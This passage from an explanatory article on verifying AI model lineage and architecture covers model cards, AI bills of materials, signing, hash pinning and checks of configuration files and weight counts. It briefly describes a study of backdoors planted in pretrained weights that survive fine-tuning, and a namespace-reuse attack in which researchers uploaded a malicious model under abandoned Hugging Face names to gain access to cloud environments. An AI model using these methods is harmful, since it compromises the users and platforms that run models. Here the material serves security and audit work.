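# Verifying the Origin and Architecture of AI Models

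## What a model is made of and what its origin can mean

Verifying the origin and architecture of an AI model means testing a supplier's claims about which model it is, what design it has, and which earlier models went into it. This is necessary because most developers now take a model that somebody else has published, change it, and publish the result under a new name. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, held 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026. According to *modelDNA* (2026), which presents a tool for testing model ancestry, the record of who modified whose model rests almost entirely on trust.

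A model's origin matters to buyers because a model can inherit licence terms and security flaws from the one it was derived from. Governments have also banned models from particular developers, chiefly the Chinese company DeepSeek, and someone must then decide whether a ban covers modified copies.

### Weights, architecture and files

A large language model takes in text and calculates which piece of text is likely to come next. The calculation uses stored numbers, called weights, which training adjusts little by little until the predictions are good. The architecture is the design of the calculation: the number and size of its layers and how they connect. Two teams can build the same architecture but train it from their own random starting weights, in which case their final weights have no common history.

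A model is stored as a short list of files. DeepSeek's download page for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model it released in January 2025, lists two weight files of 8.61 and 6.62 gigabytes. Weights are numbers, and models of this kind usually store each one in two bytes, so the two files hold about 7.6 billion weights. A 680-byte configuration file describes the architecture. The tokenizer files, about 7 megabytes in total, contain the rules for splitting text into tokens (words and fragments of words) and the number that stands for each token. A saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. A developer may save many checkpoints during a training run and publish only the last.

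A configuration file is short enough to read in full. One example on Hugging Face, from a model of the same family and size, lists 28 layers, a width of 3,584 (how many numbers represent each token as it passes between layers) and a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens. It also has a field containing "Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct", the name of the model the developer started from. The file is plain text, so anyone can change that field.

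### How developers make one model from another

Fine-tuning is further training on a fairly small set of examples chosen for some purpose. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes two common forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce the answers in a prepared set. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that earn a high score. Continued pretraining resumes the original bulk training on a large body of new text, often to improve the model's ability in one subject or language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a developer trains while leaving the original weights unchanged. The developer can ship the adapter as a separate file or merge it into the original weights.

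Three other operations need no training. Quantisation stores each weight in fewer bits, which saves memory but reduces precision somewhat. Pruning deletes weights or whole layers. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them, and a hobbyist can do it on a home computer. *Model Merging* (2026) reports that roughly 30 per cent of the models on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, came from merges. In a full family tree, a model can therefore have several parents as well as several descendants.

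Distillation differs from other ways of deriving one model from another because the new model need not receive any of the original's weights. A developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student picks up some of the teacher's behaviour, but it may have a different architecture and weights from an unrelated source.

### Four claims to keep apart

A supplier who offers "model X, hosted by us" makes at least four claims at once:

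- identity: this is the named model, and no one has swapped or altered it;
- architecture: it has the number of layers, the sizes and the connections in the documentation;
- weight lineage: its weights descend from the checkpoints the supplier lists, and from no others;
- operational control: the stated company runs it, and so receives the users' prompts and can update the model or switch it off.

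Any of these can hold while another fails. A quantised copy has the right lineage and layers, but it is a different file from the one the developer tested and may behave slightly differently. A model can match its documented architecture exactly and still descend from an undisclosed parent model. Operational control leaves no trace in the weights, since the same file can run on anyone's servers. NVIDIA's page *deepseek r1 distill qwen 7b* offers the DeepSeek model described above on the US chipmaker's own platform, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it.

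### One model with several origins

The model nvidia/AceReason-Nemotron-7B, which solves mathematics and programming problems, is a good test of what "origin" means. Its model card (the description a developer publishes alongside the weights), NVIDIA's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025), states that NVIDIA trained the model entirely by reinforcement learning, starting from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

That parent has parents of its own. DeepSeek made it, as Guo and colleagues report, by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 800,000 examples prepared with its much larger model DeepSeek-R1. Qwen is the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, explain that the mathematical models began as general Qwen2.5 base models and went through continued pretraining on more than a trillion tokens. Qwen's model card for the 7B version names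 the base as Qwen2.5-7B. The chain therefore runs:

Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) → Qwen2.5-Math-7B (Alibaba) → DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (DeepSeek) → AceReason-Nemotron-7B (NVIDIA)

The last model comes from the United States if origin means who published it and answers for it, and from China if origin means where its weights began. A checker who records only the immediate parent will write "DeepSeek", and one who follows the chain to the top will write "Alibaba". All of these answers are correct. The licence also changes along the chain. DeepSeek's model card for R1 notes that the Qwen2.5 models came under the Apache 2.0 licence. DeepSeek released its derivative under the MIT licence, and NVIDIA applies its own Open Model License.

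DeepSeek also shaped the model in a way that the chain does not record. *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how NVIDIA used DeepSeek-R1 to choose the training problems. For mathematics, NVIDIA ran R1 on each problem up to eight times and kept the problem only if the majority answer was right. For programming, it ran R1 eight times on each problem, scored the problem's difficulty from 0 to 8, and discarded those that R1 failed every time. This left about 49,000 mathematical and 8,520 programming problems. The selection transferred none of R1's weights, but R1's abilities determined which problems the new model trained on.

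A model's brand name does not reliably indicate its origin either. *Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a study by the networking company Cisco and the model-fingerprinting firm VAIL, sorted 46 of NVIDIA's Nemotron models by documented ancestry. Twenty-seven had Qwen base weights, ten had NVIDIA's own, and nine descended from the US company Meta's Llama models.

### Six kinds of supply-chain information

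Chang and colleagues argue that a single country label cannot convey all this, and they distinguish six kinds of information about a model's supply chain. The right-hand column below shows how their scheme applies to NVIDIA's model.

| Kind of information | What it covers | AceReason-Nemotron-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational attribution | Who develops, releases, licenses or distributes the model | NVIDIA; Alibaba and DeepSeek for its ancestors |
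| Model-weight provenance | The chain of checkpoints and the changes to their weights | Two Alibaba checkpoints, then one from DeepSeek |
| Data provenance | The sources of the training and evaluation data, and what developers did to them | Two existing collections of mathematics problems and several competitive-programming sites, plus everything its ancestors trained on |
| Model-mediated training influence | Models that supplied synthetic data, labels, critiques, reasoning or reward signals | DeepSeek-R1, for the parent's examples and the choice of problems; Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, for part of the text behind Qwen2.5-Math |
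| Operational control | Who hosts or updates a running system, or keeps technical authority over it | Whoever runs the copy in question |
| Behavioural characteristics | Observable similarities to other models | A matter for testing |

Country labels mislead most in the fifth row. An organisation that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines need not send the publisher any prompts or accept any updates. Chang and colleagues point out that a rule based on the publisher's country can then be too broad, because it treats a locally run foreign model as if the foreign company still had access. It can also be too narrow, because it allows a US release built from Chinese weights. The publisher's country may still matter, since sanctions or procurement preferences may depend on it directly, whatever the weights contain.

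Weight lineage bears on a different worry, that a model inherited something harmful with its weights. Chang and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment by Kurita, Michel and Neubig, who altered pretrained weights so that a backdoor (a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular input) survived later fine-tuning. A new label and another round of training therefore do not prove that a model is independent of an earlier one. Descent from a model also does not establish that any given flaw survived, so that requires a separate test of the model's behaviour.

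### Cisco's definition of a link

None of this settles when two models count as related. In April 2026 Ehsan Aghaei and three colleagues at Cisco proposed an answer, the Model Provenance Constitution, as a companion to the company's free tool for comparing weights. It confines "model provenance" to the verifiable history of how a model's trained weights came about. Two models have a link if at least one of five conditions holds:

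1. Direct descent: training of one started from a trained checkpoint of the other.
2. Indirect descent: one is a student that learned from the other by distillation.
3. Mechanical transformation: someone produced one from the other by quantisation, pruning, merging or a change of file format.
4. Identity: the two are equivalent byte for byte.
5. Transitivity: any combination of the first four connects them.

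Three training steps separate Qwen2.5-7B from AceReason-Nemotron-7B: continued pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Each step is direct descent, so under the fifth condition the link holds across the whole chain. The conditions set no threshold beyond which further training would break the link, so it holds despite the trillion tokens that Alibaba added along the way.

The Constitution also lists eight kinds of resemblance that do not count. The clearest example is Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, which have the same architecture and tokenizer but share no weights, because OpenLLaMA's developers trained it from scratch. Anyone comparing configuration files could easily mistake one for a copy of the other. Comparing the weights can distinguish the two. Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026) reports that Cisco's tool correctly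 found them unrelated.

More surprisingly, the definition also excludes different sizes within one family. Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B have no link under it, because neither supplied the other's weights. NVIDIA's AceReason-Nemotron-7B and AceReason-Nemotron-14B are also unlinked, since their weights trace back to different Qwen checkpoints. Chen and colleagues started the 14B model from DeepSeek's 14B distilled model, whose base was Qwen2.5-14B. T5 and mT5 are excluded too, because each was trained from scratch on a different body of text. A shared vocabulary, training objective or random seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices) does not count as a link either.

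Cisco gives practical reasons for defining derivation so narrowly. If a shared architecture counted as derivation, a licence claim could reach every model with that design, and a flaw found in one would raise alarms about models with similar designs that were developed independently. Weight history also gives reviewers evidence that renaming a model or editing its configuration file cannot change. In doubtful cases, the Constitution treats the models as unrelated because a false link can lead directly to a licensing accusation or a security notice, while Cisco expects later audits to catch a missed link.

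That choice suits licence disputes and the tracing of inherited flaws. It leaves out the publisher's nationality, the training data, and who hosts the model, so it is less useful to a buyer who worries about those. It also leaves out DeepSeek-R1's part in choosing NVIDIA's training problems. And a rule that bans "the models of company Y" covers every model size the company makes, whether or not their weights are related.

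Definitions of lineage differ most on distillation. Cisco counts it as a link, so its definition covers more than inherited weights. Chang and colleagues add that this means "formal" distillation, and that training on synthetic data from another model is currently not enough by itself. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, uses a stricter definition in its instructions to annotators, under which a derived model must take another model's weights. DeepSeek's distilled models are hard to classify because DeepSeek calls the process distillation, but it consisted of ordinary fine-tuning on text that R1 had helped to produce. Whether R1 belongs in the ancestry of AceReason-Nemotron-7B therefore depends on the definition the checker uses. This matters little for that model, since its immediate parent is a DeepSeek checkpoint either way. But if a developer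 took only answers from R1 and started from somebody else's weights, the definition determines whether the model has any link to DeepSeek.

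## Model cards, bills of materials and signed files

However a checker defines a link, the first evidence available is what the developer wrote about the model. Some of these records are plain text that nobody checks. Others carry a cryptographic signature, which gives definite proof, but of less than buyers often assume.

### The model card and the base-model field

A Hugging Face model card starts with labelled fields for software to read, followed by prose for people. The base_model field names the model's parent. Hugging Face turns it into a tag that also gives the type of derivative, such as a fine-tune or a quantised copy. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) used these tags to draw family trees from a snapshot of 1.86 million models. The tree that starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 has 147 members over five generations.

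The person who uploads a model fills in its metadata fields by hand. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software repositories, where package managers enforce a record of each package's version and dependencies. An uploader to Hugging Face can leave the licence and the parent blank, and the model will still run. The configuration file is harder to neglect, because the standard loading software needs it to set up the layers before reading any weights. A wrong layer count usually stops the model from loading, but a wrong parent name can remain for years because it doesn't affect whether the model works.

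Often nobody checks the entries. Cisco warns that a model card can describe a model as trained from scratch when it is a modified copy of another. It also notes that many organisations keep no clear record of their own changes after they download and fine-tune a model, so some gaps are due to carelessness.

A named parent model is still fairly good evidence, since a supplier rarely gains by falsely naming one that brings licence terms or a ban with it. An empty field provides almost no evidence, because the developer may have trained the model from scratch, forgotten to fill in the field or wanted to hide the answer.

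### What surveys of the repository found

Empty metadata fields are very common. For *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) collected the metadata of all 1.92 million models on Hugging Face in August 2025. Only 29.6 per cent had a base_model tag, and 7.1 per cent listed a training dataset. Some models without a base_model tag have no parent to declare, but the metadata alone cannot distinguish them from undeclared copies.

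Model cards also often contain little prose. A third of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had no card, and the median card was about 238 words long. Child models tended to have shorter cards than their parents, and more of those cards came from templates or automatically generated text, so documentation is often sparsest for the models with the most history to report.

Ajibode and colleagues examined 317,133 language models and found that over half of the entries for licence and for method of derivation were empty. They trained classifiers to predict the missing entries from the repository's tags and from the names of the settings in each configuration file. Filling the gaps raised the number of traceable chains of derivation methods from 31,795 to 131,788. Because the added entries are predictions, an auditor can use them to decide where to look but not to settle a dispute with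 a supplier. They also rely on tags and configuration files that the uploader can edit.

*When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a study of 1.82 million models in which 96 per cent had at least one critical field missing or incorrect. That figure combines two very different faults. A program can count blank fields, but showing that an entry is false requires independent evidence, such as a comparison of weights. The surveys are therefore a good guide to how much information is missing, but not to how often developers write something untrue.

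Licence records have the same problem, and they matter for ancestry because a licence notice often names the original developer. Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive from parent model to descendant, sometimes in conflict with the parent's terms. Models under Meta's Llama 3 licence, for example, tend to be ancestors of models labelled Apache 2.0. Jewitt and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with one of three permissive licences (MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). These licences require anyone who redistributes a work to include the licence text and copyright notice. They found that 95.8 per cent of the models lacked the full licence text, and only 3.2 per cent had both the text and the notice. Among software applications on GitHub that used such models, 74.2 per cent had both.

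An audit that follows declared links also misses every undeclared one. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026), which traces licences from datasets through models to applications, could include only models with declared training data. It does not establish whether the developers of those models follow licences better or worse than other developers. Even when links are declared, licences are often missing. *ES-Trace* (2026) cites an analysis of 232,270 declared chains, 62.3 per cent of which included at least one dataset, model or application with no declared licence.

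### Bills of materials for AI

An AI bill of materials puts this information into fixed fields that software can search. If a flaw turns up in one model, an organisation with hundreds of others can look up which of them list the flawed model as a parent. The two widely used formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, began as inventories of ordinary software and later gained fields for AI. SPDX 3.0 added an "AI profile" for models and another profile for datasets.

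SPDX records a model's ancestry by giving the parent and the derivative separate entries and specifying the relationship between them. CycloneDX lists a model as a component of the type "machine-learning-model" and records its ancestors in a section called "pedigree".

| What a checker wants to know | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Parent model | A "descendantOf" relationship to the parent | "ancestors", under "pedigree" |
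| Training data | A "trainedOn" relationship to each dataset | "datasets", in the model card section |
| Tools used to make the model | A "usesTool" relationship | "formulation", which describes how someone made the component |
| Architecture | "typeOfModel" and "hyperparameter" | "architectureFamily" and "modelArchitecture" |
| Identity of the file | "verifiedUsing", which can hold a hash | "hashes" |

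These fields can record a model's full ancestry, but someone has to enter it. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, tested how much a program could fill in from Hugging Face. They ran a free generator from OWASP, a software-security foundation, on each of the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The generator reads a model's repository, writes a CycloneDX bill and scores the bill's completeness out of 100.

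The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7. Every bill had all the required fields, such as a format version and a serial number, but the generator can fill those in by itself. The model-card fields, which cover training data, limitations and evaluation, were only 19.5 per cent complete on average. The generator found a licence for 73 per cent of the models and a dataset for 39 per cent. The dataset figure is far above the 7.1 per cent that Jewitt and colleagues found across the whole repository, so models that people use seem to have better documentation.

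The score measures only whether each field has an entry, so a card that names a false parent model would score as well as an accurate one. The generator would then copy the false name into an official-looking file. A buyer who receives a bill of materials should therefore ask whether the developer compiled it from internal training records or a program scraped it from the public card.

### What governments ask a bill to contain

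The main government guidance on bills of materials for AI is *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, which the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published in May. Germany's cybersecurity agency, the BSI, and its Italian counterpart led the work. *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (BSI, 2025) had set out the general idea the previous June. The new guidance sorts the contents of a bill of materials into seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security and performance.

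Under the guidance, the supplier should give each model's name, version, producer, licence and hash, a description of its training, and properties such as its architecture and number of weights. There is no separate field for ancestry, so the supplier should name any predecessor used for fine-tuning or distillation in the "model description", along with the model's abilities and known weaknesses. This free text will be harder for software to search than the dedicated fields in SPDX and CycloneDX. But the guidance explicitly covers distillation, so a supplier who follows it would name a teacher model even if the new model reused none of its weights. In the dataset group, the supplier should also explain how the developer created any synthetic data.

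The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which took part in the G7 work, updated its guidance for all software two months later. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) adds hashes, licences and a signature by the bill's author, but no fields specific to AI. CISA wants one producer for each component, while the G7 guidance allows several, such as the companies involved in pretraining, post-training and fine-tuning. This difference matters for derived models such as AceReason-Nemotron-7B. A bill following the G7 guidance could list Alibaba, DeepSeek and NVIDIA as the model's producers. A bill following CISA's guidance would name only NVIDIA for that component, and would include Alibaba and DeepSeek only if it also listed the earlier checkpoints.

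CISA's most useful rule for a checker is that an author who leaves out required information should state whether it is unknown or deliberately withheld. A recipient may treat a bill of materials as incomplete if its author withholds essential data. Under the first rule, a supplier would have to write "none", "unknown" or "withheld" in the parent field instead of leaving it ambiguously blank, and a buyer could later challenge a false answer as a specific misstatement.

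Neither text is compulsory. *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, contrasts the G7 guidance with the binding duties in the EU AI Act and suggests that following the guidance could help companies meet some of those duties.

### Documentation duties under the EU AI Act

Article 53 of the Act has applied since August 2025 to providers of general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can perform a wide range of tasks. A provider must keep technical documentation on the architecture, the number of weights, the training process and the origin of the training data, and give it to the EU's AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give a shorter set of information to companies that build the model into their own products. The provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

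Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence, and publish its weights and architecture, need not prepare the first two sets of documents unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Many providers of open-weight models therefore have to produce only the copyright policy and the public summary.

The Act's list of required documentation has no separate entry for a parent model. However, the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary compliance guide from July 2025, has a documentation form with fields for any general-purpose models that the provider modified or fine-tuned to make the new one, and for evidence of authenticity such as a hash.

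Companies that modify someone else's model mostly fall outside these duties. The European Commission's guidelines, also from July 2025, treat a modifier as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. A modifier above that threshold generally has to document only the modification. Fine-tuning rarely comes near the threshold. For example, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning on about 57,000 problems almost certainly used a tiny fraction of the computing power Alibaba used for pretraining. Article 53 therefore doesn't require the typical maker of a derivative to record which model it started from, although lineage is hardest to establish for these models.

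### Signing a model, step by step

A signature protects records and weights from later tampering. It relies on a hash, a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces 64 characters whether the file is a short configuration or several gigabytes of weights. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash.

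The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, released a standard way to sign models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format, and the documentation of the accompanying software, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), explains how to use it. The process has four steps:

1. The developer's program calculates a hash for each file in the model's folder, including the weights, configuration, tokenizer and model card.
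2. It writes the file names and hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with a private key, which only the developer holds, and saves the result as a separate file. The model's own files stay as they were.
4. After downloading the model, the user's program checks the signature with the matching public key. It then recalculates the hashes and compares them with the manifest.

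Because one signature covers the whole list, an attacker cannot combine the genuine weights of one release with an altered configuration file. If someone edits the parent's name in the configuration of a signed model, the fourth step fails.

The user also needs to know whose signature to expect. Developers can sign with a long-lived key or a certificate from their company. They can also use Sigstore, a free service that issues a short-lived certificate for the Google, GitHub or Microsoft account they log in with. Sigstore records each signing in a public log that nobody can alter undetected, so developers can watch for signatures they did not make. To verify a model signed this way, the user enters the expected identity and login provider. These should come from somewhere other than the download page, since an attacker who controls the page can post a malicious model with a valid signature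 under another name.

Adoption is still partial. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped develop the standard, reported that NVIDIA's model catalogue and Google's Kaggle were adopting it.

Suppose AceReason-Nemotron-7B came with a valid signature from NVIDIA. A buyer would know that NVIDIA released exactly these files and that nobody had changed them since. The model card is one of the files, so the buyer would also know that NVIDIA wrote the statement naming DeepSeek's model as the parent. The signature would be equally valid if that statement were wrong. CISA likewise says that a signature on a bill of materials can assure the recipient of its source and integrity, but that its accuracy and completeness need other checks. A signature also makes the supplier more accountable, because the supplier cannot easily deny later that it published the claim.

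### Signed statements about how a file came about

The same techniques can cover a model's history. The open framework in-toto defines a common format for signed claims about files. Each statement has a subject, which identifies the files by their hashes, and a predicate, which contains the claim. An OpenSSF model signature is an in-toto statement whose subject is the list of files. Sigstore's developers plan to use the predicate for information from the model card.

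SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, is a set of industry guidelines for securing how software is made. Its provenance statement, which fits into the in-toto format, records which system built a file, from what inputs and with what settings. In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, a discussion on the model-signing project's page, contributor ralphbean describes the model signature as evidence of integrity and authenticity, the SLSA statement as an account of how the model was built, and the bill of materials as an inventory of its components.

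For a fine-tuned model, the inputs would include the parent checkpoint and the training data, each with its hash. Such statements could form a chain. DeepSeek's statement would list the hash of the Qwen2.5-Math-7B weights as an input and the hash of its own distilled model as the output, and NVIDIA's would list that second hash as an input. A checker could then follow the chain from file to file without relying on model names.

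The chain is only as trustworthy as whoever signs each statement. SLSA's stricter levels require the build service to generate the record, so that the developer cannot write whatever it likes. That works well for ordinary software, which companies often build on a shared service. Sigstore's developers have a separate project that produces SLSA statements for models on GitHub's build service or Google's cloud. But a company that trains a large model on its own machines also produces the record itself, so others have to trust the company.

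The recording also has to happen during training. Erfan and colleagues describe AIBoMGen, a research tool that produces a signed bill with hashes of the datasets and model while the training runs. Another tool, Laminator, uses hardware to help authenticate the record, a technique that can also be used to check hosted models. Neither tool can reconstruct the history of a model that has already been trained without it.

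### Converted files

Matching hashes show that two files are identical, but hashes can differ for harmless reasons. Quantising DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B to run on a laptop changes its stored weights and therefore the hashes of its weight files. Converting the model to another file format or splitting its weights into three files instead of two also changes the hashes, even if every weight keeps its value. In each case, the developer's signature does not cover the new files, although they are made directly from the developer's model.

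Hashing each block of weights separately would solve part of the problem, since the hashes would stay the same in a new file layout as long as the numbers and their encoding didn't change. Quantisation would still change any exact hash. Sigstore's documentation mentions hashing blocks separately, but version 1.1.1 can hash only whole files and sections of files.

Whoever converts a model can sign the new file and name the original's hash as its source, but the buyer then has to trust the converter as well as the developer. A more careful buyer can download the signed original and repeat the conversion with the same software and settings. If the conversion always gives the same output, matching hashes will confirm the claim. Otherwise, the buyer can use their own converted copy, since they know its source.

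### Abandoned names and pinned versions

Many programs fetch a model from Hugging Face by its name alone, in the form author/model. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), of Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, showed in *Model Namespace Reuse* that when an organisation deletes its account, anyone can register its name. An attacker can then create a model with the old title under that name and upload malicious files. Programs that still use the old name will download them.

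The danger is harder to spot when a company has transferred its models to a new owner. Hugging Face then redirects requests from the old name to the new one, so users have no reason to update their code. If the old account disappears and an attacker registers its name, those requests go to the attacker's model instead, and users still see no interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tried the attack on two commercial platforms, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. Both offered models whose authors had left Hugging Face. The researchers registered one abandoned name from each platform's list and uploaded a model containing code that opened a connection back to their servers. When they deployed the models, they gained access to the environments that ran them. On Google's platform, the environment was a dedicated container with limited permissions. They reported the flaw to Google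 in February 2025, and Google now scans daily for models whose authors have left Hugging Face and blocks their deployment. They also found thousands of open-source projects containing names that could be registered again.

The remedy is to pin the download to a hash. Hugging Face identifies each version of a repository by a hash calculated from its contents, and a program can request a model by both name and hash. An attacker who takes over the name cannot produce different files with the same hash, so the request fails. Pinning also stops the genuine developer from changing the model without the user's knowledge.

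A pin fixes the version the user first chose, even if that version was already a bad copy, so the user should verify any signature before recording the identifier. A pin also cannot bring back a model that its author has deleted. An organisation that depends on a model should therefore keep its own copy of the files, signature, card and hashes.

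## Checking the stated architecture against the model itself

A pinned hash identifies which files a buyer has, but it doesn't show that they match the architecture stated on the model card. Anyone who has the files can check that directly by reading the configuration, listing the stored weights with their shapes, counting the weights, running the model with the standard code for its architecture, and reading any code that came with it. A customer who sees only a hosted model's outputs can check far less.

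### Reading the configuration and the tensor list

A model's weights are stored in tensors, which are tables of numbers. Most recent models on Hugging Face use the safetensors file format. Each file starts with a header that lists the name, shape and number format of every tensor in the file, and a program can read this header without downloading the rest. The header is better evidence of the architecture than the configuration is, because the shapes it lists have to fit the numbers stored after it.

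Meta's Llama 3.1 8B makes a good worked example. PaddleNLP's *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B Files* lists a 779-byte configuration, four safetensors files and an index that maps each tensor to its file. The configuration of a quantised copy on Hugging Face gives the sizes: a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, a width of 4,096, 32 layers and a feed-forward width of 14,336. (The feed-forward part of a layer processes each token separately, while the attention part lets a token draw on earlier ones.)

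The width of the keys and values has to be calculated. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token and divides them among parallel units called heads. The file lists 32 query heads, so each handles 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128 numbers. It lists only 8 heads for keys and values, so each key and value is 8 × 128 = 1,024 numbers wide.

Meta's own version of the configuration, also on Hugging Face, calls the width "dim" and lists a multiplier of 1.3 and the number 1,024 instead of the feed-forward width. Meta's code multiplies the width by four, takes two-thirds of that to get 10,922, multiplies by 1.3 and rounds up to the next multiple of 1,024, which gives 14,336 again. Anyone checking a model should compare the sizes that the code ends up using, since the field names can differ.

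### Counting the weights

These sizes determine the number of weights exactly:

| Part of the model | Shape of each tensor | Tensors | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input embedding (one row per token) | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1 | 525,336,576 |
| Attention: queries | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 | 536,870,912 |
| Attention: keys and values | 1,024 × 4,096 | 64 | 268,435,456 |
| Attention: output | 4,096 × 4,096 | 32 | 536,870,912 |
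| Feed-forward (three per layer) | 14,336 × 4,096, one of them transposed | 96 | 5,637,144,576 |
| Normalisation (two per layer) | 4,096 | 64 | 262,144 |
| Final normalisation | 4,096 | 1 | 4,096 |
| Output matrix | 128,256 × 4,096 | 1 | 525,336,576 |
| **Total** | | **291** | **8,030,261,248** |

The last matrix is there because the configuration sets "tie_word_embeddings" to false. Some models use a single matrix for both input and output, which would reduce the total here to 7,504,924,672.

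File sizes provide a rough cross-check. At two bytes per weight, the model needs 16.06 billion bytes, or 14.96 GB if a gigabyte is 1,073,741,824 bytes. PaddleNLP's list evidently uses that definition, and its four files add up to 15.0 GB. Weights are harder to count in quantised copies, such as the one on Hugging Face, which stores most weights in 4 bits. Such formats often pack several weights into one stored number, so the header can show fewer numbers than the model has weights.

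An exact parameter count can reveal details that a rounded one hides. According to Modular, a company that makes software for running models, Alibaba's Qwen3 normalises its queries and keys before attention, but its configuration file doesn't mention this step. A programmer who relied on that file would build a Llama 3 layer by mistake. The step adds two tensors of 128 weights to each of the 36 layers, or 9,216 weights in total. These are too few to change a model card's rounded count of 8.2 billion, but they appear by name in the tensor list. Modular says the configuration for Google's Gemma 3 omits the same step.

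### Running the model and reading its code

Some parts of a design have no weights, so changing them alters the model's calculations without changing the number of weights. One of NVIDIA's Llama 3 models on Hugging Face matches every size in the table above, but a setting that controls how the model represents token positions is 150,000,000 instead of 500,000.

The checker therefore has to run the model. The standard loading software normally stops if a tensor has the wrong shape, but it may only warn about a missing or leftover tensor, and it can fill a missing one with random numbers. A model that loads without warnings and predicts ordinary text well probably has the stated design. The test should include long texts, because a wrong position setting may have little effect on predictions for short ones.

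Some models come with their own Python code, which the configuration names in its "auto_map" field. Hugging Face's software runs this code only if the user enables the "trust_remote_code" option. The code can do anything the user's account can do, so a checker should read it first and run it on an isolated machine. Custom code also weakens the other checks, because it can skip stored tensors, use the same layer twice or add steps that no file lists. If a supplier claims a standard Llama design, the model should also load with the standard Llama code and give the same outputs, apart from small rounding differences. If it doesn't, the supplier should explain what the extra code is for.

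### Why identical shapes do not show descent

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is DeepSeek's fine-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. A model that another developer built from it, available on Hugging Face, has the same width, feed-forward width, and number of layers and heads as Meta's model, and it also has a separate output matrix. DeepSeek kept the vocabulary size too. Fine-tuning therefore changed the values in the tensors but not their shapes, so every line of the table applies to DeepSeek's model, including the total of 8,030,261,248 parameters.

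A perfect architectural match thus can't distinguish Meta's model from DeepSeek's, as a ban on DeepSeek would require. It also can't settle smaller disagreements, such as which version of Meta's model DeepSeek started from, because the versions have the same shapes. NVIDIA describes DeepSeek's model as built on the architecture of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's version for conversation, whereas DeepSeek names the base version as the parent.

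Shapes can also match when models have no common ancestor. Cisco notes that model families from Meta, Alibaba and Mistral use the same building blocks, including attention in which several query heads share one key and value head. Mistral 7B, released before Llama 3, has 32 layers whose tensors have exactly the shapes in the table, and only its vocabulary differs. The corresponding layers hold about 87 per cent of Llama 3.1 8B's weights, yet Meta trained that model separately.

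Tokenizers are no better as evidence of descent. Cisco gives the example of StableLM and Pythia, unrelated models that both use the tokenizer of the older GPT-NeoX. Cisco's comparison tool, *Model Provenance Kit*, therefore leaves tokenizers out of its verdict, but it does accept a matching architecture as a shortcut before it examines any weights. Its documentation labels such a pair a "Confirmed Match". That label is too strong, and Cisco itself warns in its announcement that a configuration file cannot show whether anyone copied the weights.

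A mismatch is much more informative than a match. If a supplier documents a model as Llama 3.1 8B and the files contain 28 layers of width 3,584, the document is wrong about those files. Before drawing that conclusion, a checker should rule out differences in packaging. Renaming every tensor doesn't affect the calculation, provided the code uses the new names. Programs also join tensors. For example, the Llama code in vLLM, a widely used program for running models, puts queries, keys and values under the single name "qkv_proj". For Llama 3.1 8B the joined tensor has 4,096 + 1,024 + 1,024 = 6,144 rows, and splitting it restores the usual three tensors.

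A real mismatch disproves the stated design, but it does not disprove a claim about the model's origin. A developer who prunes four layers or adds tokens to the vocabulary changes the tensor shapes, but most of the weights still come from the parent model.

### Models with two sizes

Mixture-of-experts models have two correct parameter counts. Each layer contains several feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two at a time. Its experts and attention tensors have the same shapes as those in Mistral 7B, so the arithmetic is easy:

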